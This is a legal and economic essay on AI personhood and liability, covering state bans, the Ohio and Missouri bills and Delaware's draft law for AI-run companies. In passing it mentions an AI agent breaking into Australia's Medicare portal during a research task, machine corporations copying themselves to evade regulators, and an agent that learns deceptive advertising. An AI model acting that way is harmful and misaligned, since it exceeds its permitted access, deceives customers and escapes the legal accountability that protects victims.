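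In 2018, Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, made a related objection in an open letter to the European Commission, after the European Parliament had raised the idea of "electronic persons". *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) reports that more than 150 experts signed the letter, which called the plan "nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The number later reached 220, according to UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* The signatories argued that companies are a poor model for robots because a company has human beings who represent and direct it.

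This claim is too strong as a statement about what the law can do, because legislatures can give legal personhood to almost anything. It is more convincing as a claim about incentives, since damages deter only someone who minds losing the money. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant add that a court looking for a person responsible for a robot's actions might find no one, since nobody may have directed it after its launch. But most AI systems in commercial use do have someone who set them up and takes the profits, and the danger there is that the law would stop a victim from holding that person liable.

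### Companies that can copy themselves

In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) apply the argument to companies run entirely by AI systems, which they call machine corporations. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, Markovic (2026) reports their claim that the worst penalty for such a company is a fine or dissolution. It could therefore break the law whenever the expected profit exceeded the expected fine, while a human-run competitor would also have to consider that someone might go to prison.

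Dissolution is a weak threat to a company that can copy itself. In Hoel and Aguirre's scenario, thousands of machine corporations register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator takes action against one of them, the group files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them. If the entity in the running example expected to move $900,000 of its $1 million out of reach before paying damages, it would gain only $1,500 from a precaution that costs $100,000.

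The point about prison matters more for deliberate crime than for accidents. Courts rarely imprison anyone over an ordinary product liability claim, so the main threat to human-run companies in those cases is also losing money. If one person set up the thousands of companies and collects their profits, prosecutors may be able to charge that person. The scenario is most worrying when nobody is in charge, or when investigators cannot find out who is.

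Proving guilt could be difficult too. A company's criminal guilt often depends on what its employees intended, but evidence of a machine corporation's intent would be in its reasoning logs, which might run to billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in ways that are harder for people to read. Hoel and Aguirre would ban reasoning that humans cannot read and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability for the harm those agents cause.

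They would also require every company to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They acknowledge that they have not worked out how to stop people from taking this role for pay. A hired stand-in with few assets would be as judgment-proof as the entity, although a court could send the stand-in to prison.

### Stronger models with stronger shields

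Personhood might also shield developers more as their models become more dangerous. Nadia Batenka, a law professor at Florida State University, makes this argument in a book chapter reviewed in *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. On what she calls the prevailing view, an AI system should gain more rights and duties as it becomes more autonomous or aware. She objects that this could protect developers from liability for what their more autonomous systems do.

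Suppose courts make a developer pay for 90 percent of the harm from a simple model, which they regard as a tool, but only 30 percent of the harm from an autonomous one, which they regard as more of a person. The simple model has a 2 percent chance of causing $10 million of harm, and the autonomous model has a 4 percent chance of causing the same amount. The developer then expects to pay $180,000 for the simple model and $120,000 for the autonomous one, even though the autonomous model is twice as likely to cause the harm.

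The shield also affects testing. Suppose testing costs $100,000 and prevents three quarters of accidents with either model. It saves the developer $135,000 on the simple model but only $90,000 on the autonomous one. The developer therefore tests only the simple model, although testing the autonomous one would have prevented $300,000 of expected harm.

No court has adopted such a scale, but negligence law may already have a mild version of the problem. The more independently a system acts, the more easily its developer can argue that a particular accident was unforeseeable.

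Batenka proposes inverting the scale, so that more autonomous systems get narrower personhood and their developers stay liable. The LessWrong essay notes that this leaves the familiar gap when no solvent developer can be found, and another when an AI system created the model. As the essay reads the proposal, a developer would be liable if an autonomous model attacked a power grid, but not if a simpler model explained to a user how to do it. That would protect the developers of simpler models, even though they can also prevent harm by testing. It would be safer to keep developers' liability the same however autonomous the model is. Developers would then also have no reason to make a model look more or less autonomous than it is.

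### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In the best-known case of a company denying responsibility for its chatbot, Air Canada lost. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with the airline in November 2022 after the death of a grandmother. A chatbot on its website had suggested that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking, but the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed the C$880 difference in fare, according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*.

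Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia said this argument in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) reports that the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) states that Air Canada told the tribunal the chatbot was a separate legal entity. This overstates the airline's argument, because the phrase is the tribunal's interpretation of it.

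The case shows that a company may try to disown its AI system even over a few hundred dollars. It is weaker evidence that personhood would have protected the airline. Even if the chatbot had been a legal person, as a human employee is, Air Canada would still have needed a rule releasing it from liability for its agents. Moffatt also did not need to find out who had designed the chatbot, because the airline was easy to identify and could afford to pay.

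Stanger and Schneier list other excuses. After the chatbot Grok praised Hitler, its developer xAI attributed the posts to a code update independent of the underlying model, and an apology appeared under Grok's name. Google told a Munich court that nobody should trust its AI summaries without checking them, but the court provisionally held the company responsible for them. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI argued that the boy had circumvented its safeguards. Most of these excuses blame something other than the AI system. Companies can already deny responsibility in several ways, and a badly written personhood law would add another.

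### State bans and a model bill

Several American states have responded by banning AI personhood. Alexander and Caviola's *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, September 1, 2026) lists four states with bans, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Legislators have introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho's law, the first, also covers animals and environmental entities, which were then a bigger concern than AI. AI systems already lack legal personhood, so these laws mainly stop judges from granting it.

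Newer bills also address who is liable for harm. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in the 2025–2026 session, would void any attempt to hold an AI system liable. It would instead hold "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible. Developers and manufacturers could be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm, but they would not be liable for a user's misuse unless someone proves negligence or a design defect.

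The bill therefore prevents the AI system from being used as a shield but gives developers considerable protection. In the example with 100 deployers, each deployer would pay for care and bear the remaining $50,000 of expected harm. The developer could still profit from the $1 million research program if each deployer would pay $25,000 more for a safer model. But Guerra and colleagues warn that operators may find it hard to judge how safe a machine is. If deployers can't tell which model is safer, the developer has little reason to pay for the research unless it expects victims to prove a defect.

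The bill's definition of an owner complicates this division because it includes anyone who "creates" an AI system, as well as anyone who deploys or controls one. A victim might argue that the developer is also an owner. The developer would reply that it did not direct or employ the system in the task that caused the harm, and the bill does not clearly resolve the dispute.

The Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1769* divides liability in the same way and also voids any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system. Both bills prohibit AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers of companies. The prohibition matters because, as Markovic points out, a ban on AI personhood does not by itself stop software from running an ordinary company, which is already a legal person.

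Missouri was not among the four states with a ban in September 2026. *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported in November that Ohio legislators were unlikely to pass any AI rules by their December deadline, so HB 469 will probably not become law this session.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would put more of the liability on developers. It would also deny AI systems legal personhood and prevent companies from defending themselves by saying that a model acted on its own. It would treat the most powerful models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless somebody else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts could hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with each company's share depending on its contribution to the harm. The bill would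 void contracts that pass a developer's liability on to other businesses.

In the running example, the developer would have a direct reason to pay for the research if victims could show that the untreated flaw was a defect. To decide this, courts would consider the model's testing, safety protocols and mechanisms for human control. The bill covers only general-purpose models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and could cause serious harm if left uncontrolled. Victims of a model trained with less computation, however capable it was, would have to rely on existing law.

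### Personhood without the shield

The simplest reply to the shield argument is that an AI entity's liability can be added to everyone else's rather than replacing it. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, like Leibo and colleagues, regard legal personhood as divisible. If the deployer must pay whatever the entity cannot, taking care still saves the deployer $135,000, as in the earlier example, and the shield argument fails.

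Legislatures can also bar defendants from arguing that an AI system acted alone, as California did with AB 316. That statute, now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, does not depend on whether the system is a person. It might not stop shareholders from relying on limited liability, though, because their defense rests on the company owing the money, not on the AI's autonomy.

Critics can answer that legislatures may not write the statute so carefully. A firm that saves $130,000 on every shielded deployment has a reason to lobby for a version that puts the AI system's liability in place of its own. Hoel and Aguirre also expect AI systems to use almost any rights they receive to gain more. These political predictions give legislators a reason to be wary of personhood bills, but they do not show that personhood itself removes anyone's liability.

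Another reply is that courts can "pierce the corporate veil", which means making the people behind a company pay its debts. Suppose again that the deployer owns the entity and has put $1 million into it. If courts pierce the veil with probability *q*, care saves the deployer $15,000 + *q* × $135,000, which exceeds the $100,000 cost of care only if *q* is above about 63 percent. Courts pierce the veil far less often than that if Bryson, Diamantis and Grant are right that they do so cautiously and only in exceptional cases.

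The Missouri bill would let courts pierce the corporate veil when someone had deliberately underfunded an AI company to avoid paying damages, used a corporate structure to hide liability, or controlled the risky decisions while using layers of companies to shield themselves. Ohio's bill lists nearly the same situations but starts from the opposite presumption, protecting parent companies and major stakeholders unless the victim proves that one of these situations applies. Another clause in the Ohio bill prohibits using corporate protections to evade responsibility for direct harm, so a court would have to reconcile the two provisions.

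Even under the bans, a deployer can put an AI system into an ordinary company with $1 million. If limited liability holds, care is worth $15,000 to the deployer, the same as with an AI entity. Banning AI personhood prevents a new kind of shield but leaves the existing one in place. A legislature worried about incentives would also have to decide how much money a company must have before it can operate a dangerous AI system, or when its owners should pay.

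In AI Frontiers, Alexander and Caviola call the bans premature. They argue that some form of personhood might one day help hold autonomous AI agents accountable, and that legislatures could meanwhile prohibit specific rights, such as voting or access to bank accounts. But they don't think today's language models should be legal persons, and they want any future law to preserve companies' incentives to take responsibility. They agree with much of the shield argument and disagree mainly about whether to rule out personhood now.

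They worry that the bans will be hard to undo. This is a real drawback, but a later legislature can repeal a ban. Until it does, victims can still sue the people and companies around the AI system. Repealing personhood could be harder once AI entities held property and contracts, because the entities' owners and creditors would have a lot to lose.

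## The argument for an AI entity with its own funds

Supporters of funded AI entities accept much of the shield argument. They propose giving each entity enough assets or insurance to pay for the harm it may do.

Novelli (2022), in *Legal personhood for the integration of AI systems in the social context*, makes the case for an AI entity with its own funds when nobody could have foreseen an accident. He imagines an AI agent that trades in used cars and learns by itself that an unfair practice such as bait advertising raises its profits. If the developer tested the agent properly and the user followed the instructions, a negligence claim against either fails. Strict liability would compensate the customer, but Novelli worries that making one firm pay for every such accident would discourage firms from building useful systems.

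A funded entity is meant to avoid both problems. The victim would sue the entity without having to find out which of the firms behind it had made a mistake, or whether any had. A public register would show how much money the entity held. The firms would know in advance the most they could lose, so fear of a ruinous judgment would not drive them out of the business.

The fund would also be safe from the deployer's other creditors. Suppose a deployer has $20 million in assets but owes $25 million in unsecured bank loans. A victim with a $10 million claim would share the assets with the banks and recover about $5.7 million. If an AI entity held a separate $10 million, the victim could collect all of it.

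The claim about discouraging useful activity is weaker. In the basic economic model, a strictly liable owner would go ahead with a deployment worth $200,000, because care and damages cost only $150,000. A cautious owner might still refuse to risk $10 million for an expected profit of $50,000, but ordinary liability insurance would deal with that. The claim is more convincing when the public gains much more from a new product than its producer does, since the producer then weighs all the damages against only part of the benefit.

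A fund does not have to be a legal person. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021) propose a fund because they think existing law cannot assign responsibility for some of the harm AI may cause. In Novelli's account, personhood would let the AI system manage the money itself. It could keep and invest part of its earnings and buy its own insurance, so the people who pay into the fund might pay less.

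Novelli would keep developers, deployers and users liable for their own negligence. The entity would pay only for harm caused by the system's autonomy. This removes much of the humans' shield against liability, but it also threatens the advantage of having a single defendant. Somebody must first decide whether the machine or a human was at fault, which Novelli admits may be difficult. It would help if the entity had to pay the victim first and could then recover the money from a careless developer or deployer.

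### From the Roman peculium to electronic persons

Some supporters find a precedent in Roman law. A slave could own nothing, but a master could let a slave trade with a fund called the *peculium*. People who did business with the slave could sue the master, though generally for no more than the fund was worth. Chesterman discusses how Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo apply this to AI, and quotes Pagallo calling the *peculium* a "proto-limited liability company". Chesterman objects that long-discarded laws about slavery are a poor basis for a modern proposal. Legislatures can create similar structures today without relying on those laws.

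The cap also applied only to contracts, so it affected people who had chosen to trade with the slave. If a slave injured someone, the master had to pay the damages or hand over the slave. The *peculium* is therefore a precedent for limiting what an AI entity owes its trading partners, but not its liability to people it injures, such as pedestrians.

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum brought the question into the modern debate in 1992 by asking whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. He imagined software taking over more and more of the work until one human nominally ran tens of thousands of trusts, and then a client who left the human out. A trustee that breaches its duties may owe damages, which an AI system with no assets could not pay. Solum answered, in a passage Novelli quotes, that an AI system able to insure itself at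 reasonable cost could in effect take on the liability.

Solum also explained why it can make sense to hold a thing liable. If the law made a tree liable for damage from a falling branch, somebody would have a reason to call the tree trimmers. That incentive exists only if the person loses money when the tree pays, and the same condition applies to an AI entity.

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several options for robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund for uninsured damage and, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots (paragraph 59 of its resolution on robotics). A registration number would link each robot to its fund. Another option would give manufacturers, programmers, owners and users limited liability if they paid into a fund or jointly took out insurance. That option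 would affect incentives more than any of the others, and a legislature could adopt it without making any robot a legal person. According to *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025), the EU has since moved away from electronic personhood and toward regulating AI systems by their level of risk.

Gerhard Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, expects AI to disrupt the division of responsibility between the firms that make products and the people who own and use them (*Robot, Inc*, 2019). He had already criticized the Parliament's idea in *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), where he compares the proposed fund to a company's minimum capital and thinks compulsory insurance would be more efficient. Under either arrangement, manufacturers and users would owe nothing beyond the fund or the insured amount. He writes that there may be good reasons for such a cap, but that legislators should then debate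 it and impose it directly instead of hiding it in the creation of a new kind of legal person.

He allows an exception for robots that users assemble from different makers' hardware and software. His criticism assumes that manufacturers sell robots as closed products whose safety they alone control. With an assembled robot, a victim could hardly work out which component had failed. An electronic person could then act as a "one-stop-shop", with its insurer paying the victim and pursuing whoever was responsible. Many of today's AI agents fit this exception, because one firm trains the model, others supply the tools it uses, and a deployer decides what it may do. The insurer's claims against these firms would be essential for giving them an incentive to manage risk, because otherwise the maker of the faulty component would pay nothing.

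### How much money the entity needs

The right minimum capital depends on whether its purpose is to encourage care or to compensate victims. For a strictly liable entity, the minimum capital that restores care is

*K* = *c* / (*p₀* − *p₁*).

In the running example, this gives the earlier threshold of about $6.7 million, but paying the victim in full takes $10 million. The threshold would be $5 million under negligence, and is higher here because victims don't have to prove fault.

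The $6.7 million is harder to calculate than the $10 million. A regulator would need to know what care costs and how much it reduces the risk, which is much of what a court has to establish in a negligence case. To require coverage of the whole loss, a regulator needs to estimate only the loss. Full coverage is therefore the safer rule where officials know little about the available precautions, although the largest possible loss from a general-purpose agent may be very hard to estimate.

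Delaware's draft law for companies run by AI agents contains a capital rule. Any such rule works only if the money stays in the entity and the owner cannot divide the work among many small entities.

High requirements can also keep out small operators whose deployments would benefit society. Suppose an operator with $1 million wants to run a deployment worth $300,000. Because the operator is judgment-proof, it would take no care and would cause $200,000 of expected harm, but society would still gain $100,000. A $6.7 million minimum would prevent this deployment, though it would also rightly stop the one worth $120,000. Shavell considers minimum asset requirements a blunt instrument because they select operators by wealth, which is a poor indicator of whether the activity is worthwhile.

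Setting money aside is expensive even for an operator who has it. Suppose the deployment worth $300,000 lasts a year, and money held in reserve earns two percentage points less than it would elsewhere. A $10 million reserve then costs $200,000. Adding $150,000 for care and expected damages brings the total to $350,000, so the deployment is unprofitable. With a $6.7 million reserve, the total is about $267,000 and the deployment goes ahead. The size of the required reserve can therefore determine whether a useful system runs.

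Novelli suggests a more flexible rule, under which an entity could carry out only operations that its funds adequately covered. An entity with $1 million could still take on small jobs. The rule is practical for purchases and other transactions with a known value. It would help much less in a case like the Medicare breach, where the agent's task was health research and nobody would have set aside money for a break-in.

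He leaves open whether each copy of a system needs its own fund. If each of the 100 deployments in the earlier example held $10 million, the reserves would total $1 billion. If the probabilities are annual, the deployments would together cause an average of one accident every two years with proper care. A common pool of $30 million would then cover every claim in more than 99 percent of years, as long as accidents are independent. They would not be independent if a flaw in the shared model caused them. Pooling makes the scheme much cheaper, but it also makes each deployer's carelessness cost the other members money.

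### Who pays into the fund

A fund encourages care only if the people who can prevent accidents pay less when they prevent them. Otherwise, it can compensate every victim in full without making anyone more careful. Under Novelli's proposal, everyone involved in developing, supplying and using the system would contribute. The European Parliament's resolution left open whether people would pay once, when a robot went on the market, or regularly during its life. A single payment gives nobody a reason to monitor the system afterward, unless the payer can get back what the fund does not spend.

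Equal contributions do little better. Suppose the developer covers a third of what the common fund pays out, the 100 deployers together cover another third, and their 100 users cover the rest. If one deployer takes care, the fund's expected payments fall by $150,000. But that deployer bears only one three-hundredth of the fund's costs, so it saves $500 and will not spend $100,000 on care. A user who could prevent the same harm by supervising the system would also save only $500.

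The developer has a stronger incentive because it pays for a third of all harm. Suppose a regulation makes all the deployers take care, leaving $5 million of expected harm. The $1 million research program would halve that harm and reduce the developer's expected contribution by about $833,000. This saving is close to the cost of the research but still below it, so the developer would not do it.

The American compensation program for vaccine injuries has a similar weakness. A flat tax on vaccines pays for it, so a manufacturer that makes a safer vaccine does not pay a lower tax. The pressure to improve safety has to come from elsewhere, mainly drug regulators.

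Contributions that rise with measured risk can restore the full incentive to take care. The fund would charge a deployer $200,000 if the deployer did not take the precaution and $50,000 if it did, so the precaution would save the deployer $150,000. But the fund has to charge the party that controls the precaution. If the developer, deployer and user each paid a third of the charge, the precaution would save the deployer only $50,000, which is less than its $100,000 cost.

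Such charges would affect the price a developer could get for its model, since each careful deployer would pay up to $25,000 more for a model that halved its charge. Deployers who cannot judge a model's safety themselves could compare the fund's charges for two models.

This depends on the fund being able to measure risk. Novelli would require certificates stating a system's autonomy, error rate and capacity to learn, which would help to set the charge. *Intelligent no-fault insurance for robots* recommends using machine learning to estimate risks and set premiums. An assessor can test a model and confirm that a deployer has installed monitoring software, but will find it harder to tell whether anyone reads the alerts. A user's care is even harder to measure. The fund could charge more for dangerous tasks, which would make users more reluctant to delegate them, but it would rarely know whether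 a user had checked the output.

The fund could raise contributions after an accident without observing anyone's precautions, but the increase would have to be very large. A deployer takes care only if an accident would cost it more than about $6.7 million, the same sum as the minimum capital. If the fund raised its contributions by $500,000 a year, the increase would have to last more than 13 years, and a small deployer could close down long before then. A careless deployer with a 2 percent annual risk also has about an 82 percent chance of going ten years without an accident, and so without paying anything extra. A user who needs the system for a single task has no future contributions for the fund to raise.

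Charging by accident record works better for the developer than for deployers, because the developer has a stake in every deployment and is more likely to stay in business. If safety research costs $1 million a year and prevents one accident every four years, the developer saves money when each accident would cost it more than $4 million. A well-designed fund might therefore charge deployers according to their precautions and developers according to their accident record. Users could bear part of their own losses, which would give them a reason to check the output.

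Novelli also describes a version in which the producers' fund would pay only for harm to a system's owners and users, who would themselves pay for harm to anyone else. Producers could predict their costs more easily. But the fund would then protect only people who had chosen to use the system, and a stranger harmed by it would still depend on the owner's ability to pay.

Novelli concedes that the objection about weaker prevention is "fairly well-founded", because manufacturers who share the cost of accidents have less reason to make their systems safer. He answers that car buyers still demand safer cars and that the law requires certified safety devices. But buyer demand mainly addresses risks to the buyer. In Shavell's example, a car buyer turns down a safer car because half of the benefit would go to other people. The certification requirement is a form of safety regulation, which a legislature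 could adopt with or without a fund.

### Whether existing persons could pay instead

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission concluded that the law did not need electronic persons to deal with liability. It reasoned that even harm from fully autonomous systems generally comes from risks that can be attributed to existing people or companies. Where existing law fell short, it preferred giving those people and companies new duties to creating a new kind of legal person. As an example, it considered making a driverless car liable in place of its operator. If the car had too little money, victims would try to sue the person who benefited from it. If the car had enough to pay the compensation already available under existing liability and insurance rules, making it a legal person would be a formality.

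This reasoning is convincing when the operator can pay. In the running example, a deployer with $20 million that owes full damages already takes care, and a separate fund would not make it more careful. But existing legal persons can be judgment-proof too. A startup with $1 million has no more to lose than an AI entity with $1 million, and a private user may have far less. The damages from a large enough accident could exceed even a major developer's assets.

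The law could require the startup itself to hold $10 million before it runs the system, or to buy insurance, though the effect of insurance on care depends on what the insurer can observe. Either requirement would apply to an existing legal person and would raise the same questions about cost and who is kept out. A funded entity would still have the advantage of keeping the money away from the startup's other creditors, and it could go on paying claims after the startup had closed. However, an ordinary company or a trust could hold the money and do much the same.

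A new kind of legal person is most useful for AI systems whose owners no longer exist or that never had a solvent owner. It is also hardest to find anyone to pay into the fund for these systems. The money would have to come from a system's own earnings or from a reserve that the law required before launch, and a system released illegally might have neither.

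## Delaware's draft law for companies run by AI agents

A draft bill in Delaware would put much of the funded-entity idea into law. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, would create a new legal person called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its manager. An AIC could own property, take on debts, and sue and be sued in its own name. It could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but at first it could operate only within a supervised trial.

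The owner's liability would depend mainly on the AIC's capital. If the AIC has enough, its own liability largely replaces the owner's, but if it has too little, victims may also be able to hold the owner liable under ordinary law.

### The owner and the AI manager

Every AIC has exactly one owner, whom the draft calls the "member". The owner appoints the AI agent, puts in the starting capital and receives the profits. The agent runs the business "without routine human supervision or intervention". If the AIC loses its agent, the owner has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business itself in the meantime.

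An AIC cannot continue without an owner. An owner that dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt stops being the member, and an AIC with no member must pay its debts and close. The draft therefore does nothing for AI systems without an owner, but requiring one means that somebody almost always minds when the AIC loses money.

During the trial, only Delaware companies, partnerships and trusts could apply, not individuals. An AIC may not own another AIC, but a large firm could set up an ordinary limited liability company to own one, which would put a second layer of limited liability between the firm and the victims. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized. The draft does not require them to remain so afterward, although the committee in charge of the trial could add that requirement.

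### The test of adequate capital

Under section 81-102, an AIC is adequately capitalized on a given date if it meets five conditions:

1. It is able to continue as a going concern.
2. It has sufficient capital for the businesses it is engaged in.
3. It can pay its debts as they come due.
4. Its total assets exceed its liabilities, including contingent ones, plus the minimum capital amount.
5. Its cash and cash equivalents at least equal the minimum capital amount.

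Delaware's Secretary of State sets the minimum capital amount. The draft gives no figure or formula, and it does not require the Secretary to consider how much harm an AIC could do. The Secretary could set the amount at $50,000 for every AIC or at $10 million for a risky business. In the running example, a strictly liable AIC needs about $6.7 million in capital before it has a reason to take care. The draft also does not prevent an owner from dividing one AIC's work among several.

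Suppose the minimum is $500,000. An AIC with $1 million in cash and no debts meets the two numerical conditions. Contingent liabilities are debts that depend on an uncertain event, such as losing a lawsuit, and accountants would not normally count an accident that has not happened. Even if they did, the AIC would still meet the conditions, because the expected harm from a careless system in the running example is $200,000 and the AIC would need just over $700,000.

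The requirement of "sufficient capital" could matter more. A court might take it to mean enough money for daily operations, and $1 million may well cover that. Or it might require enough to pay for the accidents such a business can cause, which would be $10 million. Owners will not know which until a court decides. Some may add capital to be safe, but none will have the certainty about their losses that a fund is meant to provide.

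The owner can take out profits as long as the AIC still passes the test afterward. A successful AIC therefore doesn't have to build up a larger fund, and strangers can't count on much more than the minimum. An owner that takes out too much has to return the excess only if it knew the payment broke the rule. The cash requirement also has a small gap, since short-term securities that the AIC has pledged to a lender would count toward it. The definition of cash excludes pledged bank balances, but the definition of cash equivalents has no such exclusion.

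### When the owner is liable

Section 81-303 begins with the usual rule for companies, that the owner does not owe the AIC's debts merely by being the owner. Subsection (c) also blocks two arguments that a victim might make under ordinary law, if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time of the act or omission. The first is that the AIC was the owner's agent, so the owner must pay as an employer pays for an employee. The second is that the AIC was only an instrument of the owner, with no real independence.

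The timing favors the owner. If the AIC had enough capital on the day its agent made the mistake, the owner keeps this protection even when the damages turn out to be ten times what the AIC owns. The draft does not specify who must prove what the AIC's finances were on that day, and an injured stranger would not know.

Failing the capital test only lets the victim make the two arguments again, and she must still win one of them to hold the owner liable. As with piercing the corporate veil, a wealthy owner of a $1 million AIC has a reason to take care only if victims would win more than about 63 percent of the time.

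Even when the AIC has adequate capital, its owner is liable for using it to commit fraud or willfully violate the law. This exception is broader than the word "willful" suggests, because the draft includes violations where the person committing them *should have known* that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. An owner that tells its agent to ignore a safety regulation clearly falls within the exception. But if an owner deploys a poorly tested agent that breaks the regulation by itself, the owner can argue that it never "used" the AIC to break the law. Many accidents also involve no such violation.

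The owner is also liable if it caused or allowed the AIC to do business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. This gives owners a reason to check that the agent stays within that purpose, but little reason to check how carefully it works. If an AIC formed to run delivery robots starts giving medical advice, its owner may have to pay for the bad advice, but this rule would not make the owner liable if one of the robots hit a pedestrian, because running the robots is the AIC's stated purpose. Owners would also gain from describing the purpose broadly, although the draft requires a "reasonably detailed" description and officials must approve each test.

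Section 81-302(c) may give the owner more reason to be careful than either exception. It preserves the owner's liability under other law for its own conduct, so a victim could sue the owner for negligence in choosing, configuring or monitoring the agent, regardless of the AIC's capital. Suppose victims can prove a careless owner's negligence with probability *q*, and a careful owner never loses such a case. If the AIC has $1 million and is strictly liable, an owner that can pay the rest of the damages expects to lose $20,000 + *q* × $180,000 without care and $105,000 with it, so it takes care if *q* is above about 47 percent.

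That may be optimistic. An owner could argue that a statute that lets an AI agent manage the business without routine supervision cannot also require the owner to supervise the agent. The argument is weaker for decisions the owner clearly makes itself, such as which agent to appoint and how much to test it. The draft gives the owner a duty of care toward the AIC, but only the owner can sue in the AIC's name, so the owner would have to sue itself to enforce that duty. A receiver or bankruptcy trustee might be able to bring the claim instead.

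### A company with $1 million that causes $10 million of harm

The protection in section 81-303 is hard to reconcile with two later provisions. Section 81-402 requires the owner to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Under section 81-403 the owner owes this money to the AIC, and the AIC's creditors can enforce the debt.

Suppose an AIC has $1 million, no debts and a minimum capital amount of $500,000. Its agent causes an accident, and the victims win $10 million. To be adequately capitalized again, the AIC needs more than $10.5 million, so the owner would have to put in over $9.5 million. Of that, $9 million would go to the victims and the rest would stay in the AIC. If this is what the draft means, the owner's liability is very close to unlimited.

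The owner would answer that section 81-303 protects it from paying the AIC's debts even indirectly, "by way of contribution or otherwise". It could also point to the winding-up rules. An owner can dissolve its AIC at any time, and those rules let later claimants collect from the owner only what the AIC paid out to it after dissolution. The victims would reply that the duty to add capital is a separate debt that arose before the dissolution, and that a power to enforce this duty is of little use to creditors if the power ends when they need it.

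A court might take a middle position and treat the duty as a condition of staying in business. An owner whose AIC had lost its capital would have to add more or close the AIC. Creditors could then demand only the capital that was missing before the accident. If the AIC should have had $3 million but had only $1 million at that point, they could demand $2 million.

The table shows what each reading would mean for a strictly liable AIC with $1 million whose owner has another $20 million. It assumes that neither exception applies and that nobody can prove that the owner itself was negligent.

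| Reading of the draft | Owner adds for victims | Victims receive | Value of care to the owner | Takes care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner may close the AIC and owes nothing more | $0 | $1 million | $15,000 | No |
| The owner owes the $2 million missing before the accident | $2 million | $3 million | $45,000 | No |
| The owner must restore the AIC's capital after the accident | $9 million | $10 million | $150,000 | Yes |

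The draft leaves the choice between strict liability and negligence to existing tort law, but the last column would be the same under negligence.

A duty to restore capital protects victims only up to the amount the owner can pay. If the owner is a limited liability company with $2 million of its own, victims receive at most $3 million and taking care is again worth $45,000. The owner would need about $5.7 million outside the AIC before it had a reason to take care.

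Section 81-704 requires the AIC to reimburse the owner for what a lawsuit costs the owner as a member, unless the claim arises from a breach of the owner's fiduciary duties or an improper payout. These exceptions don't cover failing to add capital. Taken literally, an owner that creditors had forced to pay in $9 million could demand the money back from the AIC, which would then be $9 million short again. This is probably a drafting mistake. Even in normal use, the clause reduces the money available to victims. If the owner spends $200,000 defending itself, reimbursing it cuts the AIC's $1 million to $800,000. Liability insurance might have made up the difference, but it is optional.

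The wording of the duty to add capital favors the victims, although the draft's overall design favors the owner. Almost all of the draft's effect on care depends on whether the damages from an accident count toward the capital that the owner must restore, and legislators could end the dispute by stating whether they do.

### What the agent knew and intended

Hoel and Aguirre worry that evidence of a machine corporation's intent could be buried in billions of documents. Section 81-103 deals with this by presuming that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or could derive from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen. If an agent misstated the mileage of cars that its AIC sold to a business, the business would not have to search the agent's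 logs for proof that the agent meant to deceive.

These presumptions do not extend to the owner. They make it easier to win a judgment against a company with $1 million, but they do not help a victim show what the owner knew. They could even make it harder to collect, because liability policies commonly exclude harm the insured intended, and an insurer might cite the presumptions to refuse payment.

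Suppose an AIC had been running the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal. The law would presume that the agent intended the break-in, so the AIC would probably have committed a willful violation. Section 81-303's exceptions still wouldn't apply to the AIC's owner unless the owner had used the AIC for the break-in, or had allowed business that it should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. An owner that knew about similar incidents might have trouble denying that it had allowed such business, but it could argue that a break-in during a research task is a malfunction rather than a line of business.

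### The model's developer

The Delaware House of Representatives draft gives the developer of the model behind the agent no duties and no protection. It only requires the AIC's operating agreement to summarize how the agent works and how it was trained. A victim could still sue the developer for negligence or a defective product, and she would have more reason to try because she can collect so little from a $1 million AIC.

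This preserves developers' safety incentives only where victims can prove a defect. Otherwise, a developer that supplies 100 thinly funded AICs has as little reason to make its model safer as one that supplies 100 shielded deployers.

A developer might also own an AIC. As the owner, it would be protected against the AIC's debts, but section 81-302(c) leaves it liable for its own conduct, which arguably includes training a defective model.

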